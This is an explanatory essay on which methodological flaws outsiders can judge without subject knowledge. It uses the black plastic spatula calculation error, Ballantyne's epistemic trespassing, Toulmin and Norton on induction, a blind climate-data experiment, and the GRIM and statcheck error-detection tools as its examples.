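# Which Methodological Flaws Can Outsiders Judge? Content-Neutral and Domain-Dependent Criticism

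## What a methodological critique claims, and who counts as an outsider

A methodological critique is a criticism of how researchers chose their cases, measured them, did the calculations or drew a conclusion. Critics often come from other fields, as when a statistician finds a flaw in a nutrition paper or a physicist finds one in an economics paper. Whether such a critic knows enough to be right depends a good deal on the flaw. A critique is content-neutral if the flaw shows in the numbers alone, so that the criticism would stand even if someone relabelled every variable in the data. A domain-dependent critique is sound only given facts about the subject, such as how large effects usually are, what an instrument records or what causes what. This report asks which flaws a person can judge without knowing the subject, and what someone who has found a real flaw may then say about the study's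 conclusion.

### Sixty times seven thousand

In *From e-waste to living space*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) tested black plastic household goods on the US market for flame retardants, chemicals that manufacturers put into the casings of televisions and computers. These chemicals serve no purpose in a spatula and probably get there because recyclers melt down old electronics and sell the plastic. Two of the three researchers work for Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group.

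One passage of the paper dealt with a single retardant, BDE-209, and with how much of it a person might swallow by cooking with a contaminated utensil. The authors' estimate was 34,700 nanograms a day. For scale, they compared this with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a daily intake that the agency considers unlikely to do appreciable harm over a lifetime. For BDE-209 the reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, so an adult of 60 kg gets a limit of

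60 × 7,000 = 420,000 nanograms a day.

The paper gave the limit as 42,000 and said that the estimated intake "would approach" the reference dose. The intake is 83% of that figure, but 8% of the correct limit, 420,000.

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, set out the mistake in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use*. Newspapers gave Schwarcz the credit, among them the Los Angeles Times, in *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024). The dates make this a little less certain. Toxic-Free Future, in *Update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025), thanked unnamed scientists and put the authors' request for a correction at 26 November 2024. Schwarcz's piece went up on the McGill site on 6 December, by the date in *How did the press do on that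 black spatula story* (2024). (It had run in the Montreal Gazette first, so Schwarcz may still have been the one who told them.)

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) published *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* in mid-December. They changed the wording to "remains an order of magnitude lower than" the reference dose and added that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion. Liu explained in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the comparison provided context and was not among the key findings.

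### Detection, diagnosis, size, verdict

"They got the sum wrong, so the scare was nonsense" contains at least four claims: that something is wrong (detection), why it is wrong (diagnosis), how much the error changes the result (size), and what to believe now (verdict). A critic can be right about the earlier claims and still be badly wrong about the verdict.

Finding this error took only a calculator, because the product of 60 and 7,000 doesn't depend on what the numbers measure. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort named after the case, uses language models to look for errors in scientific papers, on the view that even an AI reviewer could have caught this one. But someone still has to check. The statistician Andrew Gelman suspects that the authors didn't because the wrong number suited their story so well. In *How a simple math error sparked a panic*, Gelman (2024) is more forgiving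 of the reviewers, who had all those zeros to get through. Schwarcz also complained about the zeros. In micrograms the calculation is 60 × 7 = 420, and a printed 42 would have looked odd at once.

The error also seemed easy to diagnose as a lost zero, which Liu called a "typo". But the same passage contained a second error, whose diagnosis is still disputed. In July 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) cut the exposure estimate itself from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day in a second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. They wrote that they had misinterpreted a formula from a 2018 experiment in which other researchers heated pieces of black utensils in oil. The corrected calculation is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, where 250,000 is the median concentration in four contaminated utensils, in nanograms per gram of plastic, and 0.117 is the share that passes into the oil.

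Mark Jones, an industrial chemist whose letter to the journal led to this second correction, has a different explanation. In *A Failed Quest*, Jones says that the authors averaged all 20 items they had analysed in full, including toys and hair accessories, and printed the result as a median for kitchen utensils. Jones reports that the authors deny this. The arithmetic gives Jones's account some support. The average concentration over the 20 items was 1,095,000 nanograms per gram, and the corrected formula converts that to about 34,600, within half a percent of the number in the original paper. The match could be a coincidence, but that seems unlikely.

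The effect of the lost zero is again simple to work out. It made the intake look ten times closer to the limit than it was, whatever the true intake. The effect of the second error depends on how people use the utensils. Jones objects that nobody fries with a pasta server, and that the average should include utensils with no measurable BDE-209. If only the spatulas touch hot oil, the average over the nine kitchen items is 176 nanograms. Jones would put the figure at zero, because the contaminated samples came from the handles and the 2018 experiment found that hardly anything passes through the skin. Liu and colleagues reply that it is unknown whether a handle touches the oil.

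| Version | Intake (ng/day) | Limit (ng/day) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| First correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| Second correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |
| Jones, only spatulas in hot oil | 176 | 420,000 | 0.04% |

The second row misled people who had followed the story carefully. Scientific American told readers in December 2024 that the exposure estimate was still correct. Critics had found one mistake, and it was easy to assume they had also checked the exposure estimate.

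Whether 8% of the limit is safe, or 2%, depends on what the limit represents, which arithmetic alone can't establish. The EPA's *2,2',3,3',4,4',5,5',6,6'-Decabromodiphenyl ether (BDE-209)* (2008) traces the limit to an experiment in which newborn male mice each got a single dose. Mice given 20.1 milligrams per kilogram on their third day of life behaved differently for months afterwards. The agency saw no adverse effect at 2.22 milligrams per kilogram. It divided 2.22 by 300 (ten because people may be more sensitive than mice, ten because some people are more sensitive than others, and three because the mice had only one dose) to get about 0.007 milligrams, or 7,000 nanograms. The agency rates its confidence in this figure as low and describes reference doses in general as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, so the limit may be off by as much as the famous slip. Toxicologists don't usually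 treat such a number as a border between safe and unsafe, and the EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) warns at some length against doing so.

Much of the worry involved cancer, which this reference dose does not cover and the agency estimates separately. If the agency's straight-line extrapolation from rats holds, 7,900 nanograms a day adds a lifetime cancer risk of at most about one in ten million for a 60 kg adult. That is reassuring, but a critic who stopped at "8% of the limit" would not have known that cancer risk needed a separate check.

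Even people with excellent training can easily slip at this stage. In *Black spatulas*, Thomas Lumley (2025), a professor of biostatistics, correctly explains that the reference dose is an amount that should have no effect, not a dangerous one. But Lumley then mistakenly assumes that the harmless dose was the highest the mice received, and infers from this a further, possibly large, margin of safety. The same experiment included a dose nine times higher, which did have effects.

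People who agreed about the multiplication drew different conclusions. Schwarcz would keep the spatula but wanted the chemicals out of it. The authors said their recommendations stood because they had set out to learn whether the retardants were present at all. Gelman thought the advice to individuals might survive but the case for urgent policy was weaker. He argued that if the authors had printed 8% and the truth had been 80%, they would surely have called that a big deal, so the reverse should count too.

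Gelman's test seems right, and applying it requires no knowledge of toxicology. It does not challenge the chemical finding, which Stuart Harrad, an environmental chemist who worked on the 2018 experiment, called "perfectly plausible". Toxic-Free Future fairly notes that the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. But the abstract did include the 34,700 figure and the claim that it exceeded what people take in from dust and diet. The second correction therefore affects a more central part of the paper than the first, which makes "conclusions unchanged" harder to accept the second time.

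### Some statistical vocabulary

A *sample* is the set of cases that researchers examine, usually to learn about a larger group. Liu and colleagues screened a sample of 203 products for bromine, then fully analysed the 20 most likely to contain retardants. They found retardants in 17, which is 85% of the 20 and about 8% of the 203. The Los Angeles Times reported that 85% of the 203 contained them.

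The *mean* is the ordinary average, the total divided by the number of cases. One heavily contaminated object can raise it a lot, so researchers often prefer the median, the middle value when the cases are sorted.

Liu and colleagues also reported "significantly" higher levels in the types of plastic that electronics makers favour. In statistics, that word normally refers to a small *p-value*. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference and the test's other assumptions held. Many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the finding is false.

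A *confidence interval* gives a range in place of a single estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that, if its assumptions hold, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

A *prior* is how probable a claim was, or which effect sizes were plausible, before anyone saw the study's data. Harrad already knew of earlier work that had found flame retardants in toys and utensils, and so was not very surprised by the new contamination result. A reader who had never heard of the problem would have had little idea what to expect.

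### Experts, outsiders and trespassers

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has given the most useful account of who is inside a field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) defines a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow, so a field need not match a university department. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert doesn't need a degree or a job title, and can be wrong. Newton, for example, was an expert on the physics of his day but held many mistaken views about it.

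An outsider, then, is anyone who lacks the evidence or the skills, whatever they may know about other things. Epistemic trespassing is narrower. It is what experts do when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Ballantyne's first example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel Prizes and came to insist that huge doses of vitamin C could cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefit; Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. A layperson with the same opinion would be an outsider too, but not a trespasser of the sort Ballantyne has in mind. Looking into another field's questions is not trespassing either. Ballantyne thinks that is often fine, and reserves the complaint for people who come back with confident answers. (Even some of those may be within their rights, as Ballantyne allows.)

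Trespassing is more common because many questions are what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws in palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether to throw out a black spatula is also a hybridized question, because answering it requires measuring the retardant in the plastic, working out how much gets into the food, and knowing what it does in the body. Harrad is an expert on how much reaches the oil, but that doesn't by itself make Harrad an expert on the behaviour of newborn mice. For a question like this, it makes little sense to classify a critic simply as an insider or an outsider. Schwarcz, Jones, Gelman and Lumley were each well equipped to judge some steps and less well equipped to judge others.

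In a footnote, Ballantyne asks whether Socrates was trespassing when he showed that Athens' politicians, poets and craftsmen knew less than they supposed. Ballantyne answers that he was not necessarily trespassing, because one of his methods was to draw out contradictions, and seeing that someone holds inconsistent statements may not require competence in their field. The spatula paper contained this kind of inconsistency. A body weight of 60 kg, a dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram and a limit of 42,000 cannot all be right, but the inconsistency alone does not show which number is wrong. If the agency's dose had been 700, the limit of 42,000 would have been correct and the misprint would have been in the dose. To rule that out, someone had to check the dose in the EPA's file.

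## Is any criticism free of subject matter?

A criticism is content-neutral if it still holds however we rename the things the researchers measured, for example by turning kilograms of body weight into pallets on a lorry. The renaming must not change the numbers, the logical words ("all", "some", "not"), or anything the authors state about how the numbers fit together. If some renaming makes the criticism wrong, or makes it impossible to tell whether it is right, the critic was relying on a fact about the subject.

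The criticism of the lost zero in the flame-retardant paper passes this relabelling test. A lorry with 60 pallets of 7,000 bricks each carries 420,000 bricks, so a delivery note for 42,000 is wrong. Mark Jones's objection to counting pasta servers in the average fails the test, because if the utensils were parcels and the retardant were postage, a reader could not tell which parcels to leave out.

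Multiplying 60 by 7,000 gives the limit only because the EPA states its dose per kilogram of body weight. A renaming that removed this fact would leave three unrelated numbers and nothing to criticise. The GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for a given number of answers, likewise works only if the answers were whole numbers. So even the cleanest cases depend on a condition that someone has to check.

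The test has a loophole, because any criticism will pass if the critic puts enough of its assumptions into an "if" clause. "If pasta servers never touch hot oil, an average for hot oil should leave them out" survives every renaming, since it is now a logical claim about As and Bs. But the critic gains little, because the only disputed point, whether pasta servers touch hot oil, is now an assumption. The test is probably most useful for showing what a critic has to assume, so that one can ask who is able to check it. Any reader can look up whether a questionnaire took whole-number answers, but it is harder to tell whether the handle of a spatula touches the oil.

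A criticism can look purely mathematical and still depend on subject matter. Suppose a critic objects to a curved line through some data because a straight line fits equally well and is simpler. The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, points out that a law gives a straight line only for certain choices of variable, and that people who study growth have good reason to try exponential curves first. For anything cyclic, they would try sines and cosines. The critic's advice would therefore be good if the data recorded the stretch of a spring, but bad if the same numbers recorded the height of the tide.

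How easy a criticism is to make also doesn't determine whether it depends on subject matter. Anyone who cooks can see the point about pasta servers, but it still relies on knowledge of cooking. Checking a forty-page proof may be beyond nearly everyone, yet it requires no facts about the world. The critic's profession doesn't settle the question either, since a chemist caught the lost zero, which was an arithmetic error.

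### Toulmin's fields of argument

Stephen Toulmin drew a similar line for arguments in general in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He analyses an argument by imagining a challenger. If someone claims that Harry is a British subject, the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker offers a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept this and still ask "How do you get there?" More facts about Harry won't answer that question. The speaker has to produce a general licence for going from facts of one kind to claims of another, which Toulmin calls a warrant. Here the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

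The layout of datum, warrant and claim is the same in every field of argument and, as Godden summarises the view, certain words, such as "cannot", have the same force in all of them. Fields differ in their types of data, the backing for their warrants and their standards for judging the result. A speaker who says "cannot" is always telling the listener to rule something out, but the grounds for ruling it out differ. For example, multiplication shows that the limit in the spatula paper cannot be 42,000. If Jones is right, experiments in which chemists heated plastic in oil show that the retardant in a coated handle cannot get far into the food.

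An outsider can therefore always ask for the warrant, but often can't judge it. Judging whether birth in Bermuda makes a person British, for example, takes knowledge of nationality law. Even a warrant too obvious to be worth stating can depend on its subject matter. The most trivial warrant in Toulmin's examples, that anything red will not also be black, fails the relabelling test because it becomes false if we replace the colours with "tall" and "thin".

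*Toulmin's Logical Types* repeats the usual complaint that Toulmin never defined a field very clearly. Martínez García thinks Toulmin meant the notion only to draw attention to standards that depend on the subject, not as a tool for sorting arguments. Godden worries that separate standards for separate fields lead to relativism. That would be serious for outside critics, because the members of a field could answer any objection by saying that they do things differently. The relabelling test at least partly avoids both problems, because it requires no list of fields and a criticism that passes it holds in all of them.

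### Norton's argument that all induction is local

Norton's view is more radical than Toulmin's, because it covers every inference that goes beyond its evidence, including those that look like pure method. Norton starts from two arguments with the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The first is so safe that chemists print melting points in textbooks after measuring a few samples. Relabelling "bismuth" as "wax" makes the argument weak, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whereas samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties.

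Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, turns this into a general argument with two premises.

The first premise is that inductive inference is *ampliative*, meaning that the conclusion says more than the premises do. If all winters are snowy, then some winters are snowy, whatever "winter" and "snowy" mean. But if all past winters in a town were snowy, the next one may not be, because the climate may be warming. For any inductive inference, one can describe a world in which it would probably fail. Anyone who makes the inference is making a factual assumption that the actual world is not like that. Norton argues that the truth of this assumption is all that justifies the inference. In Norton's view, a general rule of good reasoning can't provide part of the justification, because the rule would also add something to the premises. It would therefore fail in some worlds, and one would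 again have to assume that this isn't one of them.

(A good inference can still have a false conclusion. If the climate is stable and a snowless winter comes along anyway, the forecaster has lost a reasonable bet. That differs from having had no grounds to bet, and a critic who knows only that a prediction failed can't tell which of the two happened.)

The second premise is that no single fact licenses all inductive inferences. The best-known candidate is John Stuart Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform. Taken literally, the principle is false, since the world varies in almost every respect. If it means only that nature is uniform in some respects, it is true but doesn't help, because the difficulty is knowing which ones. Norton concludes that the licensing facts hold only within limited domains, a view summed up in the slogan "all induction is local." One could combine all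 the local facts into a universal one, but an inference about bismuth would still use only the part about elements.

The second premise seems weaker than the first. Norton supports it mainly by showing that each of the best-known general schemes fails somewhere, which is itself an inference from a sample.

A puzzle of Norton's shows how little the form of the evidence provides by itself. A series begins 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are the odd primes (counting 1 as a prime), and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. One might hope that probability theory would choose between them. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence E, gives for the first two hypotheses:

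P(odd | E) / P(prime | E) = [P(E | odd) / P(E | prime)] × [P(odd) / P(prime)]

Both hypotheses predict 1, 3, 5, 7 with certainty, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and seeing the numbers doesn't change the odds. Someone who first thought the odd numbers were three times as likely as the primes still thinks so.

We can answer once we know what the numbers measure. Galileo held that the distances a falling body covers in successive equal intervals stand in the ratios 1 : 3 : 5 : 7, whatever the length of the interval. Doubling the interval adds the odd numbers in pairs, giving 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratios 1 : 3 : 5. If the sequence instead continued with the primes, as 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, the sums would be 4, 12 and 24, or 1 : 3 : 6, so the primes fail the test. More generally, the only laws that keep their ratios under any change of unit make the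 distance in the t-th interval proportional to tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ, for some positive number p. The first two distances require 2ᵖ − 1 = 3, so p is 2 and the next number is 9. Proving the general result takes mathematics that Galileo didn't have but no physics; the only physical claim is that the choice of unit makes no difference.

### Replies to Norton

In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) replies to a full journal issue of criticism. One critic, Alan Baker, would keep the general rules as defaults, to follow until someone gives a reason not to. Outsiders could then apply the rules and leave the exceptions to experts. Norton objects that the rules are not even mostly right. Marie Curie inferred from tiny samples that radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. The samples were also in Paris, but nobody would infer that all radium chloride is in Paris. Generalizing from the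 samples fails for almost any property one might pick.

This is a fair point about descriptions picked at random, but researchers don't pick them at random, and an outsider who adopts a paper's terms gains some of the authors' knowledge. A default may therefore do better in practice than Norton allows, as long as the critic drops it when somebody who knows the subject objects. Norton could reply, probably correctly, that any success would then come from the borrowed knowledge.

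*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises a second objection, that the main disputes between theories of induction concern its proper standards and aims, which no fact about the material will settle. In Julian Reiss's example, classical and Bayesian statisticians can accept all the same facts about a study and still disagree about whether it matters why researchers stopped collecting data when they did. Norton replies that the agreed facts don't include the ones that would justify using either method, and that perhaps no such facts exist, in which case one or both methods are unwarranted. The reply is consistent, but it gives a working statistician little idea what to look for. If Reiss is right, a criticism can be free of subject matter and still depend on a contested view of what statistics is for.

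Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn raise an older problem, which is that each licensing fact needs support from a further fact. They think these facts must become more and more general until the reasoning is circular. Norton accepts that there are circles but considers them harmless, because facts in a mature science support one another in all directions, so no one has to find a starting point. Whichever side is right, generalizing about bismuth is still safer than generalizing about wax.

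### What Norton's view leaves standing

Deduction does not depend on subject matter. Someone with no idea what an electron is can still see that if all electrons have spin half, then some do. Deduction can also rule out hypotheses. The numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 exclude the hypothesis that the series is 1, 2, 3, 4, and Norton insists that this is not an inductive result. Finding a contradiction in a paper is also deductive.

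Much of statistics is also free of subject matter, if the use of probabilities is justified. In the prolog to *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton describes the manipulations of Bayes' theorem as deductive, so the answer follows once the probabilities are in place. But the decision to use probabilities at all needs a local fact to support it. In a randomised trial, the fact is that someone really did assign the patients at random. A critic needs only arithmetic to recompute a p-value from the printed figures by the paper's own method, but relies on the randomisation to say what the p-value shows about the treatment. When John Earman complained that the book undervalues Bayesian methods, Norton replied that he was arguing only against the idea that they apply everywhere.

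The loophole in the relabelling test also has a legitimate use. Adding the licensing fact as a premise can turn an induction into a deduction, or nearly so. If every sample of an element melts at the same temperature and this sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, then all samples of bismuth do. The risk of error remains, but it now lies in a definite statement that people can check against evidence, rather than in a vague rule. The best argument for conditional criticism is probably that a critic who writes out the "if" shows the experts exactly what to check.

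Even deduction can depend on subject matter, because words change their meaning with context. Norton compares two uses of "some". In "for some x, the quotient 1/x is undefined", the single case x = 0 is enough. In "some voters disapprove of the governor's decision", it takes more than one voter. An outsider who finds a contradiction in a paper may have misread a word that the field uses in its own way. For example, a trial report can correctly give a 12% difference between two groups and also state that they did not differ significantly, because "significantly" refers to statistical significance.

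Detecting a flaw can therefore be purely deductive, but reaching a verdict about the world can't, because the verdict always goes beyond the numbers in the paper. This follows from Norton's first premise alone, so a reader who still hopes for a universal rule of induction can accept it.

### Climate data in disguise

In 2016 Stephan Lewandowsky, Timothy Ballard, Klaus Oberauer and Rasmus Benestad published an experiment that came close to the relabelling test. They collected typical claims about climate data from people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change. They relabelled the data and the claims, then asked economists and statisticians who did not know where the numbers came from to judge both these claims and mainstream readings of the same data.

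The University of Queensland's *Blind study fails to support deniers* (2016) reports that one of the six scenarios presented Arctic sea ice as the profits of a fictitious Supreme Widget Corporation. The others used a trade surplus, the population of rural towns (standing in for the world's glaciers), agricultural output, world lithium production and global currency trading. The 52 participants were 22 economists with at least a master's degree and 30 statisticians from a university mathematics department in England and an online statistics bulletin board.

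In the widget scenario, participants had to say whether profits had fallen consistently between 1989 and 2009 or had recovered. The second reading has some basis in the data, since Ballard explains that ice levels in 2009 passed those of 1989, but only in April.

In *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky describes how the team combined the ratings into a correctness score, which was positive when the experts endorsed a claim and negative when they rejected it. The great majority of judgments supported the mainstream statements and rejected the contrarian ones. Participants also extended the series into the future, and most of their projections agreed with those of climate scientists.

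The Oxford physicist Jonathan Jones objected in the Washington Post that the researchers had chosen both the data set and the "consensus" claim to go with it, which made it "essentially trivial" to construct cases where the data favoured the consensus. Jones added that many of the real arguments are about which data set to use and over what period. *It is essentially trivial, says Jonathan Jones. Indeed, says Stephan Lewandowsky* (Sou, 2016), a blog post openly hostile to Jones, includes an emailed reply from Lewandowsky. He wrote that the team had not just picked six scenarios that worked, but had used a Google search and a separate experiment with climate experts to establish that the scenarios were representative of contrarian arguments.

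If that separate experiment was sound, it is a good answer to the charge of hand-picking. It is a weaker answer to the objection about data sets, because a participant who sees one series can't judge whether another would have been better, and choosing between temperature records requires some knowledge of how they were compiled. Lewandowsky partly agrees with the charge of triviality, calling the results "entirely unsurprising" at one level. Most glaciers are shrinking, and the line goes down whatever its label. The blinding is still useful because nobody can attribute these judgments to loyalty to climate science, as they might if climate scientists had made them.

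The exceptions to the main result were some contrarian claims that depend on a very short stretch of data. Lewandowsky reports that these were harder to recognise as misleading when the series was relabelled as, for example, a balance of trade, presumably because a short-run change in trade can be real news. Criticism of these claims therefore fails the relabelling test, since people judged the same claim about the same numbers differently when the series had a different name. Anyone with all twelve months of data can see that April is unusual, but judging whether six weeks is too short a period to show anything requires knowing how the thing being measured normally behaves.

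The disguises also replaced the subject matter instead of removing it. Glaciers became rural towns, and economists know things about towns. Using letters in place of names would have been a purer test, but the experts might then have had too little information to judge whether a claim was misleading.

What nobody could have learned from the disguised series is why the numbers moved. Falling widget profits are no evidence about carbon dioxide. Someone who accepts that the ice is shrinking and blames the sun makes a claim that this experiment did not touch. Lewandowsky draws the broad conclusion that "denialist claims" do not deserve the same attention as scientific statements. That may well be right, but the blind test supports it only for claims about trends. (It would also have been of limited use in the dispute over the hockey-stick graph of past temperatures, which was partly about how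 researchers had processed the data before there was a curve to look at.)

### Neutrality in degrees

Few whole critiques are free of subject matter, but many contain a step that is. The term "content-neutral" is therefore better applied to single steps, and as a matter of degree, depending on how much the critic has to assume and how easily someone else can check it. For example, "Only April was above its 1989 level" requires only the table of figures. "So there was no real recovery" also requires the assumption that one month is a poor guide to the year, which is safe for sea ice and most companies but would be wrong for a toyshop in December. "The ice shrank because the air got warmer" requires knowledge of physics.

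## Numbers that cannot be right

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) is about as close to content-neutral as any criticism in regular use. A critic takes an average and a number of people from a paper, checks that each person answered with a whole number, and can then sometimes prove, without knowing the question, that the average is impossible. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduce it in *The GRIM test* with an invented study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, giving an average of 5.19 on a scale from 1 to 7.

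Whole-number answers add up to a whole-number total, and the average is that total divided by 28. A printed 5.19 could be the rounded form of anything from 5.185 up to 5.195, so the total has to lie between

28 × 5.185 = 145.18 and 28 × 5.195 = 145.46.

No whole-number total for 28 people gives an average of 5.19, since 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21. A quick way to check this on a calculator is to multiply the average by the number of people (145.32), round to the nearest whole number (145), divide by the number of people again (5.18) and compare the result with the printed average. The average of 3.87 reported for the 27 students who drank plain water is also impossible, since totals of 104 and 105 give 3.85 and 3.89.

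If each student instead answered three questions about flying pigs and the researchers averaged all the answers, an average of 5.19 is possible. The 28 students then gave 84 answers, and for the average to round to 5.19, their total must lie between 435.54 and 436.38. The whole number 436 falls in that range. Unlike the error in 60 × 7,000 = 42,000, then, an error in 5.19 depends on how the answers were collected. The average is impossible if each student gave one whole-number answer, so someone has to find out whether they did.

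An explanation of this kind has to work for every number in the paper, though. With three questions, the water drinkers gave 81 answers, and no total of 81 answers produces a mean of 3.87. Two questions would make 3.87 possible but not 5.19. At least four questions are needed to make both possible. A critic who is told "it was a composite score" can therefore often check that claim with the same arithmetic.

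### What lay behind the impossible averages

Brown and Heathers tried the test on articles published from 2011 to 2015 in three leading psychology journals. They searched for articles containing the word "Likert", the usual name for rating scales that run from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They examined 260 articles and set aside 189, mostly because the samples were too large or the data were unsuitable. Of the remaining 71 articles, 36 had at least one inconsistent average, and 16 had several.

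The 36 papers with impossible numbers make up half of the testable papers but only 14% of those examined, so they don't show that half of psychology papers contain such numbers. A paper was counted even if only one of dozens of averages was wrong, and Brown and Heathers judged the problems minor in 15 of the 36.

They requested the data behind the other 21 papers. Nine authors sent some data or checked the figures themselves, and all nine papers contained real reporting errors. In at least five, the error was wholly or largely in the reported number of participants. For example, authors had dropped some participants from an analysis without changing the count, so the average could still be correct. In another paper, someone had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so for one condition the formula counted the first group's average and spread as two extra participants in the second group.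 Elsewhere, the difference between two whole-number answers was recorded as 1.5, which is impossible.

The consequences also varied. Of the papers the test flagged, Brown and Heathers thought one didn't need a correction, while in another they found so many mistakes in the analysis that they saw a strong case for retraction. They had also misread one of the nine papers, mistaking a composite measure for a single rating. The averages they had flagged on that measure were fine, though the paper had other faults.

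Nine papers is a small sample, and authors who share data may be more careful than authors who don't. Brown and Heathers expected never to receive eight of the data sets they requested, five of them because the authors refused. Those refusals are worrying because some of the journals make authors promise to share their data, but they aren't evidence about what the data contain.

### Standard deviations and p-values

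The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average, can also take only certain values when the answers are whole numbers. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, discovered this by having a computer list the possibilities. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, calculated here with division by five. For five whole numbers, it can only be 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4 and so on, and a variance of 0.16 occurs only with averages that end in .2 or .8.

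Allard later found a shortcut that needs only school algebra. If n people have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the sum of their squared answers is

(n − 1) × s² + n × m².

Squares of whole numbers are whole numbers, so this sum must be whole. It must also be even when the plain total is even and odd when the total is odd, because squaring never changes whether a number is odd or even. Allard's example comes from the affair of the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, whose papers about pizza diners *Statistical heartburn* examined with both tests. Eighteen people rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten, with an average of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.47. The average is possible, since a total of 62 gives it. After allowing for rounding, the sum of squares must lie between 316.9 and 317.7, so it can only be 317. But 317 is odd and 62 is even, so no set of eighteen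 whole-number answers fits both figures. (Some programs divide by n instead of n − 1. That would make the sum 323, which is odd as well.)

The program Statcheck searches a paper's text for statistical tests, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic printed beside it, and flags any mismatch. A mismatch is "gross" if it changes whether the result counts as significant. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found gross mismatches in 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Deliberate misreporting could produce this difference, but so could authors checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, without any intent to deceive.

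Interpreting a flag from statcheck requires some idea of how common errors are in the literature being checked, because the error rate affects how many flags are false alarms. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, validation studies found that the program catches more than 83% of inconsistent results and correctly passes more than 96% of consistent ones. At those lower bounds, if 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, statcheck flags 83 wrong results and 36 correct ones, so 30% of its flags are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags about 17 wrong results and 39 correct ones, so most of its flags are false.

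People also disagree about what should count as a false alarm. Critics of statcheck, including the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, object that it flags p-values that researchers adjusted on purpose. If someone ran five tests and multiplied a p-value of 0.008 by five to allow for that, the printed 0.04 won't match the unadjusted statistic next to it. A defender can answer that the paper should have mentioned the adjustment there. That seems fair, but the paper is then being criticized for poor labelling rather than miscalculation.

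Many correct flags concern trivial errors. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports that statcheck flagged 12 of 36 results of one type of test, none of them gross, and that most seemed to come from rounding, typing slips or habits such as printing "p = .000". Even a gross mismatch can be harmless. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles, after leaving out one article in which all 15 flagged tests were wrong. One of those tests had a chi-square statistic of 9.8 and "120" printed as its degrees of freedom, the number that determines which version of the test applies. The printed p-value was .002, and statcheck recomputed it as 1. With one degree of freedom, 9.8 does give .002. Very likely the 120 was the number of participants, printed in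 the wrong place, and the p-value was correct.

### Five conditions

The July 2026 preprint *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* lists five conditions that must hold for a GRIM failure to be meaningful.

The test works only on data that are whole numbers. Ten patients whose symptom checklists yield whole-number totals cannot average 56.47, because an average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal. A quality-of-life index in the same trial may be a weighted score, in which case the test doesn't apply to it. Age may or may not qualify, because some researchers record completed years and others calculate fractions from dates of birth. Sometimes a critic has to guess whether people answered in whole numbers. Brown and Heathers thought that participants who could offer up to five dollars might well offer $1.50, but that people estimating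 their distance from a live tarantula in inches would be unlikely to use fractions. Even vote counts may include fractions. Anaya mentions that Magic Johnson received 304.5 votes for basketball's Most Valuable Player in 1983, which is possible only if, say, somebody split a vote.

The average must also be an average of the raw answers. If the average combines several questions, the critic has to count answers instead of people, as with the 84 answers about pigs.

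The number of people must be the number included in that particular average. Participants skip questions and researchers exclude some participants, so this number may be smaller than the one in the methods section. This difference was the most common source of problems in Brown and Heathers's nine papers.

The critic must know how many decimals the authors kept. If 16 people give whole-number answers, an average of 3.4, rounded to one decimal, is possible because totals of 54 and 55 both produce it. If the authors meant 3.40 and their software dropped the zero, the average is impossible, because the total would have to lie between 54.32 and 54.48, and there is no whole number in that range.

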